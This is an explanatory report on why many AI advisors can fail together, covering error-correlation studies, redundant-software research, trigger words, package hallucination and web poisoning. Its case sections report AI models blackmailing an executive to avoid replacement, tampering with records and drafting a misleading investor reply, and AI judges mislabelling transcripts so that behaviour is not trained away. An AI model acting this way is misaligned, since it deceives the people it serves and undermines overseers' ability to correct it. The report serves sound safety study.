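The first explanation Spiro lists is overlap in training data. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a pattern that would fit it. All 15 of their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers shifted towards about a million. But this bias explained only 17% of the common error in the median model. With the bias removed, different models' errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that similar training text, features of the questions and a faulty answer key could each produce such a correlation. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions made little difference.

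Models can also lack the same information. One Colombian question depended on a Constitutional Court ruling from 2024, too recent for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models got it right. Two more questions were about a government resolution whose text the prompt didn't include, and at most one model answered each correctly. If the port buyer's home government had added its veto clause last month, every agency's model might have missed it, even if the models came from different developers.

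Similar training methods are a second possible cause. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Wu and colleagues compared three versions of one model on the book reviews. The version without this further training gave almost uniformly positive reviews to 5.9% of the books, compared with 45% for a version trained on example conversations and 82% for the version trained on human ratings. Training on ratings seems to narrow what one model writes, but this doesn't show that it leads rival models to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge answers using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was very short, with about 200 examples, so commercial training could have a different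 effect.

Shared lineage matters most when one model is nearly a copy of another. Two Llama models from Meta, one built by adding image reading to the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found an even closer match between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. An agency that bought one to check the other would, in effect, have got the same mistakes from two suppliers.

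Apart from such close matches, whether two models share a developer does little to predict whether they make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was only 0.05 higher for models from the same developer than for models from different ones. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models, including three versions of Gemini, and found about the same correlation across developers as within Google. Manrique and colleagues also report that their models grouped by ability more than by developer. But they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, so accurate models would group together even if their mistakes were unrelated.

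Some questions have one wrong answer that models are especially likely to choose. Kohli's models too often judged that two sentences contradicted each other, and this error accounted for about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models got wrong. In the Colombian test, models tended to choose a specific option when the right answer was "none" or "both". The multiple-choice format can also lead models to the same wrong answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it followed the letters when Ali rotated the options. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference is unlikely to explain much of the overlap among leading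 models. It also can't explain the overlap in Kohli's sentence task, which had no lettered options.

### How much agreement to expect

If a question misleads almost everyone, agreement on the wrong answer may reflect the question more than the models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two of them had helped raise the concern about shared mistakes, Garg as an author of the study of 350 models and Raghavan as an author of the hiring theorem.

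Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors fall at random, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose that neither model ever fails on the easier half of the questions, and each fails at random on 40% of the rest. Both will then be wrong on 8% of all questions, even though one model's failure on any given question doesn't make the other's more likely. Using a baseline based only on the models' overall accuracy would make this look like excess agreement.

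Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, counting tempting wrong options as harder to reject. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This is a serious problem for the comparison of 60% with 33%, which assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting.

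The correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models no longer looked alike, but their similarity reappeared as models from other developers were added. With only OpenAI's models in the data, a question they all get wrong looks hard, and it takes results from a different kind of model to show that it isn't. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions and the models can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave the Helm result undecided. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement depended on who had built the models, not on which subjects the models were good at, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture.

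Other findings are more reliable because they measure difficulty from outside the group under test. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed. The nine-model panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters would have been, and difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of the smaller open-weight models. Accounting for it barely changed the average correlation among the six leading models on one set of questions, from 0.465 to 0.467, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Neither check is complete, because a question can be easy for people or small models and still mislead every leading model, though that shared weakness still matters to someone relying on leading models.

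*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts directly for tempting wrong answers. The study tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question led models to the same wrong answer, and included this in a baseline for the shared errors expected by chance. Pairs still shared more errors than the baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how alike the two models were. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so part of the excess probably still comes from some questions being harder for both models.

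All the models answered the same exam questions, so something about the models themselves must explain at least part of the variation between pairs. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by checking how much space a file-compression program saved when it stored their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts together. After a correction for which characters the texts used, the most similar pairs had almost twice the excess shared errors of the least similar pairs. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors. The link with writing is modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 between difference in writing and shared error after adjusting for accuracy and meaning.

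The objection applies most strongly to Spiro's 0.77, because that measure would be high even for unrelated forecasts. The 87% from the Colombian study is also not corrected for tempting options. The study's voting result doesn't depend on that correction, because the vote fell well short of what independent models would have achieved.

For the minister, the dispute over baselines affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger. If every model misses the veto clause because the statute is badly drafted, the five papers are just as wrong as if a training flaw had caused the omission. But a badly drafted statute may also mislead human analysts and models from other developers, so replacing the shared model would help less. Raw rates of joint failure are therefore better for estimating how often the advisors will be wrong together, while corrected rates better show how much the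 minister could gain by having the agencies use different models.

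## Why an inconsistent model can still mislead many advisors at once

A model that ministries trust may mislead its users only occasionally, about port law one day and farm subsidies the next, with no apparent pattern. If these failures depend on the question, a minister who puts one question to five agencies that use the model exposes all five to the same failure. The model would be unlikely to mislead all five at once if its failures instead depended on chance in each session.

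Let t(x) be the chance that the model gives a misleading answer to question x. Suppose k advisors ask x in separate sessions and rely on the answers. The model samples its words independently in each session, so the chance that it misleads all k advisors is t(x)ᵏ. Over many questions, the chance is the average of t(x)ᵏ, weighted by how often advisors ask each question.

The simpler calculation, raising the model's overall failure rate to the power k, is correct only if every question is equally likely to go wrong. The table compares three models that each give misleading answers 2% of the time and are each used by five agencies.

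| Model | When it misleads | Misleads all five | Misleads a majority | The five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2% of the time on every question | 3 in a billion | 0.008% | 9.6% |
| Coin-toss | Half the time on 4% of questions | 0.125% | 2% | 3.75% |
| Blind-spot | Always on 2% of questions | 2% | 2% | 0% |

The blind-spot model is inconsistent in the everyday sense, since it is reliable on 98% of questions but not on the other 2%, which may have nothing obvious in common. This does not protect the minister, because inconsistency helps only when the model answers the same question differently from one session to the next.

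An agency that tested each model once on 1,000 questions would find about 20 misleading answers from each, and could not tell the models apart without asking every question at least twice. If the first answer to a question was misleading, the second would also be misleading 2% of the time for the scattered model, half the time for the coin-toss model, and every time for the blind-spot model.

Varied answers may not help a minister who simply counts votes. On the questions that give the coin-toss model trouble, a majority of the five agencies is wrong half the time, just as a single agency would be. But the five papers conflict on 15 out of 16 of these questions, so a minister who investigates every conflict is much safer than one who goes with the majority. Voting can even do harm if a model is wrong more often than right on the questions that give it trouble. A model that misleads 80% of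 the time on 2.5% of questions misleads a single agency on 2% of all questions, but a majority of five on 2.4%.

These figures treat all misleading answers to a question as the same, which suits a yes-or-no question. In longer papers, the model might omit the veto clause for one agency and misdescribe the buyer's owners for another, and the mismatch could alert the minister. If the model always misleads on a question but picks one of three false accounts at random for each agency, all five agencies report the same one only 1 time in 81.

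### The same problem in software

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most of the programs agreed on. Estimates of the benefit usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) replaced this assumption with t(x), the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input x, which can differ from one input to another. They then averaged the chance of a failed majority over all inputs. Their formula includes the chance that all k programs fail, which is the average of t(x)ᵏ.

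Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only if the proportion of programs that fail on an input is the same for practically every input. For two programs, the chance of joint failure exceeds the chance under independence by exactly the variance of that proportion across inputs. For the same reason, two AI models that struggle with the same half of an exam fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

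When the safety target is strict, small differences in how many programs fail on each input can greatly increase the number of programs needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, five would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but here 17 are needed. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they chose these numbers for illustration.

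Knight and Leveson (1986) collected such data in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

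Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that caused one of the Virginia programs to fail.

Some of these failures came from identical misunderstandings, but programs that shared a misunderstanding did not always fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not quite true at a computer's limited precision. This fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another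 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Predicting joint failures therefore requires knowing both whether two products have the same flaw and whether it takes effect on the same questions.

The programs were short, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. But the result does show that people who work separately can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others, and the five agencies are worse off because they share a single product. Suppose the agencies could either all use one model picked at random from a list, or each pick one at random from that list. On average, an agency would be wrong equally often either way. But on every question, the chance that all five are wrong is at least as high when they share a model.

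### What tests of incoherence measure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether capable AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and, for exam questions, also varied the worked examples that came with it. They then split the model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always repeats its mistakes and 1 if every mistake is inconsistent.

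For yes-or-no questions, this measure has a simple connection to t(x). Score a misleading answer as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The mean squared error on question x is then t(x), the squared bias is t(x)², and the variance is t(x)(1 − t(x)). Error-incoherence is therefore

1 − (average of t(x)²)/(average of t(x)).

The fraction is the chance that the model, having misled one advisor, would also mislead a second who asked the same question. Error-incoherence is therefore the chance that the second advisor would get the right answer and could expose the mistake. It is 98% for the scattered model, 50% for the coin-toss model and 0% for the blind-spot model.

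The blind-spot model thus counts as perfectly coherent, even if its mistakes are unrelated and serve no purpose. A critic raised a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), noting that a broken model that always gives the same answer, whatever the question, would count as extremely coherent. A member of the research team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. A low incoherence score is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal, but the minister can infer from it that if one of the five agencies makes a mistake, the others will probably make it too.

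Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4 and for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. If policy analysis follows the same pattern, agencies that ask a model for a long legal analysis may disagree more often when it is wrong than agencies that ask it for a date.

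The pattern may not hold for every task. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, 91% of the median model's error was shared across its answers, which corresponds to an error-incoherence of only about 9%.

Like the correlation between pairs of advisors, error-incoherence does not determine how often all five agencies are wrong. It is an average, so it can obscure a small group of questions on which the model always fails. For example, a model might mislead every time on 1% of questions and 1% of the time on the rest. It would be wrong about 2% of the time overall and have an error-incoherence of 49%, almost identical to the coin-toss model on both measures. But it would mislead all five agencies 1% of the time, eight times as often as the coin-toss model does.

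Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A developer could build a similar step into a product to make it more reliable. Most customers would benefit, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to notice. Suppose a model misleads 60% of the time on a certain question. If five agencies each ask once, it misleads all five 7.8% of the time. If the product makes 15 attempts internally for each answer and reports the majority result, it misleads each agency 79% of the time and all five 30% of the time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in separately written programs, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may make their failures less varied.

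### Failing together without a plan

The calculation does not require the model to have a goal or its copies to communicate. Every session starts from the same trained model and receives the same question, so if the question contains a trigger (a feature that makes misbehaviour more likely), every session is exposed to it. For example, a model might tend to overlook exceptions in a schedule at the end of a statute. This could lead it to omit a foreign veto from a paper on ports and a safety exemption from a paper on fishing, even if nobody benefits from both mistakes.

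A lasting goal would add other dangers. A model with the goal of making the port sale go ahead could slant its answers to many related questions and behave well whenever it expected a check. Copies that exchanged messages could keep their answers consistent through several rounds of questions. But five agencies can get the same wrong answer to one question even if the model has no lasting goal and its copies exchange no messages. An investigator who looked for a motive or for messages between sessions might find neither and wrongly conclude that the five papers were independent.

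*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the best-known account of AI systems failing together, gives goals a larger role. Training rewards good performance, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, so training could produce such systems by accident. At first they would be useful, for instance by giving sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Eventually society might depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing at once, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Systems that seek influence would then have less reason to behave well, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a collapse.

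Part of this collapse does not depend on the systems' goals. A shock puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and they malfunction. Their malfunctions make conditions more unusual for other systems, which then fail too. Christiano expects frightened people to add to the breakdown.

The port agencies' mistakes can happen without such a chain of events, but a shock could still make them more frequent by changing what people ask. Suppose the blind-spot model always fails on questions about emergency port powers, and that a blockade raises these from 2% to 30% of the agencies' questions. The model would then mislead all five agencies 30% of the time, although the model itself had not changed. A failure rate measured in normal times can therefore badly understate the danger in a crisis.

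### Whether separate deployments have the same flaws

Agencies may adapt a model to their own work, or buy models from different developers, so they won't necessarily share blind spots. But the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be much alike in their alignment, meaning whether they try to do what people want. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model, perhaps with a little extra training. Competitors who build their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers use one generation of AI to help build the next, the flaws of the first may carry over.

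Developers who copy one another's methods may also copy the methods' weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could make such techniques fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques could fail under the same conditions, though they also found notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a planted flaw that appeared only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. If rival developers rely on the same training, it could leave similar flaws in all their models.

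Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that systems built with similar algorithms could still differ in alignment, because organisations fine-tune their models for different tasks on different data. Shah expected alignment to depend heavily on this fine-tuning. He did think systems would end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them safe. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning affects alignment only up to a point. Once a model is general enough to do many tasks, further training or a well-chosen prompt mostly determines which task it does, without changing whether it is really trying to do it. When Shah asked whether this applied to GPT-3, a leading model at the time, Hubinger suggested that it applies to systems that pursue a fairly coherent objective of their own, but admitted being quite uncertain.

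Hubinger's answer is about a model's objectives, so it gives little reason to think that a gap in a model's knowledge would survive fine-tuning. An agency that fine-tuned the model on port statutes might well stop it from overlooking the schedules. But Shah's objection is also weaker than usual in the port case, because it relies on organisations having different tasks. Five agencies that review the same foreign takeovers could easily fine-tune on the same past cases, and agencies that only write prompts won't gain any variety from fine-tuning.

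Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about whether a serious failure would come with a warning. Hubinger expected deceptive systems to wait until they could act together, so there would be no smaller failures to learn from. Shah thought that less capable systems would try to deceive people and get caught. A model that misleads people occasionally and without a plan would not wait, so its mistakes should start to appear as soon as people use it. But an agency that catches one may correct only its own paper and not tell the other four agencies.

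### What could separate the advisors

So far, we have assumed that all five agencies have the same chance of getting a misleading answer to a given question. In practice, this chance also depends on what each analyst gives the model besides the question. Hägele and colleagues varied only the model's random choices and the worked examples, so their results don't show how much an analyst's own material would change the answers.

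Private documents offer the clearest protection, because one of them may contain the missing fact. Suppose the model leaves out a vital clause on 2% of questions unless the analyst attaches the full statute, and each of five agencies independently has a 30% chance of attaching it. All five then miss the clause on 0.34% of questions instead of 2%. The protection disappears if they all attach the same material. If the minister's office sends every agency the same briefing pack, an error in it can mislead all five, including an agency that would otherwise have got the right answer.

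Rewording a question helps only when the mistake depends on the wording. An agency that asks about the buyer's statutes in their original language might avoid a mistake in a popular English summary. But if the model never learned about the veto clause, rewording the question is unlikely to reveal it. In Ding's university course, students who wrote their own prompts often got the same wrong answer.

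If an assistant carries information over from earlier conversations, its answers could differ between advisors. A customs lawyer who has spent a month correcting the model about foreign vetoes may get a better answer than a colleague who opened an account yesterday. Stored history can also introduce mistakes, such as a wrong assumption the lawyer made weeks ago, but these are less likely to reach all five agencies.

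Flattery, a model's tendency to agree with the view a user has expressed, could also make the papers differ. If the finance ministry favours the sale and the customs service opposes it, the model may support both, and the minister will at least see a conflict. But the papers then reflect what the analysts already believed, with better arguments and no new evidence. Suppose the model always endorses an analyst's first guess, and each first guess is wrong 20% of the time. If the five analysts guess independently, all five papers are wrong 0.032% of the time, the same as without the model. If they all adopt the view they know the minister holds, which is also wrong 20% of the time, all five papers are wrong 20% of the time.

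## Recorded cases of triggers shared across users and models

Since 2025, researchers and companies have documented several triggers that could affect many users of a model at once, such as a word in the prompt, a gap in web coverage of a topic, an update from the developer, or a threat to replace the model. None of these cases involved a deceptive model misleading many separate advisors about one consequential decision. Most occurred in tests designed to provoke the behaviour, and the clearest case from ordinary use affected people asking about unrelated things.

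### Politically sensitive words

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download. The security company CrowdStrike had the model write code for 50 tasks and added a few irrelevant words about the customer to some of the prompts. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), 19% of the code had severe vulnerabilities when the prompt contained no such words, compared with 27.2% when it described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure.

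In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and one left the page for managing user accounts open to anybody. A website for football fans also had flaws, but they were much milder.

The sensitive words were in the system prompt, an instruction that a company writes once for its assistant, so they would affect every employee who used it. They could also affect different contractors working for one client, since each would probably describe the client to the model. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so other people's copies should behave the same way. CrowdStrike also found similar, often stronger, biases in a smaller model DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. A contractor using the smaller model might think it had avoided R1's flaws.

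The Tibet prompt added about eight vulnerable answers per hundred. If five contractors' answers failed independently at these rates, mentioning Tibet would raise the chance that all five wrote vulnerable code sixfold, but only to 0.15%. The true chance is probably higher, because some tasks are harder than others. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, so it could check how often all five answers were vulnerable, but it published only averages for the main test.

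The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 27.2% figure is 68 of 250 answers, and CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of words. Some combinations would look worse than the baseline by chance, so a figure picked from the high end probably exaggerates the effect. Another AI model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person also graded.

An independent attempt to reproduce the result failed. gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four approaches, none of which showed a noticeable effect from CrowdStrike's trigger words. One used 20 tasks with five answers each. Another used 282 samples and a program that scans code for known flaws instead of an AI judge.

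These tests were too small to settle the matter. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of 100 answers with 100 others would detect the difference only about three times in ten, and a comparison of 282 with 282 about two times in three. In the first approach, the AI judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without trigger words, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replication team had no background in security.

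The cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have accidentally linked certain words with bad behaviour in general.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers download ready-made packages from public indexes such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and code models often recommend which ones to use. Sometimes the model invents a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains how an attacker can collect the names that popular models invent frequently and register them. Programmers who follow the model's advice then install the attacker's packages.

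The attack works only if a model invents the same package name again for someone else. The same repetition would also lead five agencies to the same mistake. Researchers have studied invented names on a large scale. *PackMonitor* describes an earlier study that collected more than a million package recommendations from 16 models, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares newer models' results with those of a 2024 study that used the same prompts. But an overall rate of invented names doesn't show how often five programmers who ask the same question would all be told to install the same fake package.

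*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that they rarely invented names in routine tasks but did so much more often when the prompt was designed to invite it. When a model kept failing, passing the request to another model from the same family fixed only 16.5% of the remaining failures. The study did not test whether a model from a different family would have done better.

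Checking that a package exists would not catch about half of the names these models invented, because those names were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Suppose five contractors recommend the same package to a ministry, and an official looks it up before approving it. If an attacker has registered the name, the official will find the package and may take this as confirmation of the contractors' advice.

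### False claims planted on the web

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so the same false page can mislead several of them, even if their developers trained them separately. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They focused on Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, reports that the test covered 15 of the network's false claims.

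The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, debunked them in 48.2% of cases and gave no clear answer in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. These averages don't show how often the chatbots failed together. All ten might have repeated the same five claims, which would be a serious shared failure. If each had instead repeated a third of the claims independently, the chance of all ten repeating a given claim would have been about 1 in 59,000.

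Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the result to a deliberate campaign to influence AI models by flooding the web with propaganda. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little support for this. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

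Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda website, but only four of these used it to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that appeared in Pravda stories but not in mainstream coverage. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns mostly poor sources.

In their figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 misleading answers, so the four chatbots did not fail equally. Gemini's repeated answers to the same prompt differed 17% of the time on whether they supported the false claim. Given its overall failure rate of 13.5%, this implies that if Gemini misled one user, it would mislead a second user with the same prompt about 37% of the time. Gemini's failures were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, though 14 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

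Both explanations can be true, because a campaign can fill a gap on purpose. Lawfare describes both false stories that spread through fringe websites until they appear in search results and direct attempts to corrupt chatbots. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the think tank ISD, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids.

The wording of a question also seems to affect which sources chatbots cite. Odessa Journal reports an experiment in which researchers asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones. An answer can cite these media without endorsing their claims.

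Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to come across such claims, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. But analysts are often paid to ask such questions. There may be little reliable writing in English about a foreign port operator's ownership or its home government's veto powers, and a buyer could publish misleading pages to help the sale go through. Five agencies whose chatbots searched the web could all find those pages, even if the chatbots came from different developers.

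### One update for every user

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

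Several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own probably combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and most signals from a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

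A trial that relies on users' approval is unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoy. The fault also becomes harder to spot by comparing users once everybody has the update. During the trial, most users still had the old version and could have served as a comparison group. After 25 April, two ministries comparing their ChatGPT answers could have found the same new tone in both and assumed it was normal.

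The update changed the model for its users simultaneously, but it didn't necessarily give them all the same false answer, since a flattering model can give opposite advice to people with opposite views. OpenAI has not published how much the answers changed or how many decisions they affected. If the minister's five agencies had all been using ChatGPT, the update would have reached them within two days without any of them buying or choosing anything. If their analysts had already favoured the port sale, the model could have made all five more confident.

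Central control also let OpenAI fix the problem quickly by restoring the old version for everyone, whereas DeepSeek cannot withdraw the copies of R1 that people have downloaded.

### Threats, conflicting goals and requests to hide evidence

A situation can also act as a trigger, even for models from different developers. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations from 2025 in which 16 models acted as agents with access to a fictional company's email. In one simulation, the model has a goal of promoting American interests, but the company is changing direction. The model learns that an executive will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

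Anthropic had refined the scenario to provoke two of its own models, so its success on other models was surprising. The scenario also closed off most alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the situation was the trigger.

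The models did not all respond to the same part of the scenario. When the replacement model had the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 86% of the time, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. Models that had seemed to fail together can therefore behave differently after a small change in circumstances.

*From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in this and two other scenarios. The table shows blackmail rates from that paper, except for Claude Opus 4, whose rate comes from Anthropic's original test.

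| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 94% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

The trigger no longer works on some leading models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. It attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to the models' initial training on text, which later safety training did too little to discourage. Rival developers train on much of the same text, which could help explain why the behaviour was so widespread, but Anthropic studied only its own models.

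A score of zero may partly reflect a model recognising the test. In its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test. In Anthropic's original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. Training on similar scenarios can also lower the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after such training, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

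The models in these simulations were acting as agents, not advisors, and Anthropic knew of no such incident in real use. A threatening email is also easier to notice than a missing clause.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation that is closer to misleading advice. The founder of a failed startup asks an AI agent to tell investors that $180,000 is left to share out. The company's files also record a $35,000 payment to the founder, who later asks the agent to remove it from a spreadsheet. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 also drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that explained the missing money as ordinary closing costs.

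Here the user wanted to mislead the investors, and the model helped. This suggests that separate advisors could mislead someone in the same way even if their models come from different developers. If a company paid five consultants to describe its finances and asked each to leave out the same payment, several different models might comply. The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in practice.

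### Wrong labels from related models

The same study includes a test that comes closer to five advisors answering one question. Developers often use an AI model to judge another model's behaviour, and they may use its verdicts to train future models. Lynch and colleagues selected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI models, and others political surveillance. The judge had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But Lynch and colleagues also told the judge in its prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

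Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (Claude Mythos Preview) of calls. Among models from other developers, the rates were 14% for Kimi K2.6, 12% for DeepSeek V4, 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Much of the error came from what the models were told the label would be used for. When they were told instead that developers would use "compliant" transcripts as the bad examples, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% and Mythos Preview's fell from 86% to 17%, though the transcripts and correct answers were the same.

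If a developer asked all five Claude models to judge one of these transcripts and followed the majority, the majority would be wrong about 93% of the time and all five would be wrong 27% of the time, even if their errors were otherwise independent. Sharing a developer did little to predict shared mistakes on exam questions, but it seems to have mattered a great deal here. The choice of transcripts may explain part of the difference, because Lynch and colleagues picked issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and searched less hard for issues that might sway other models.

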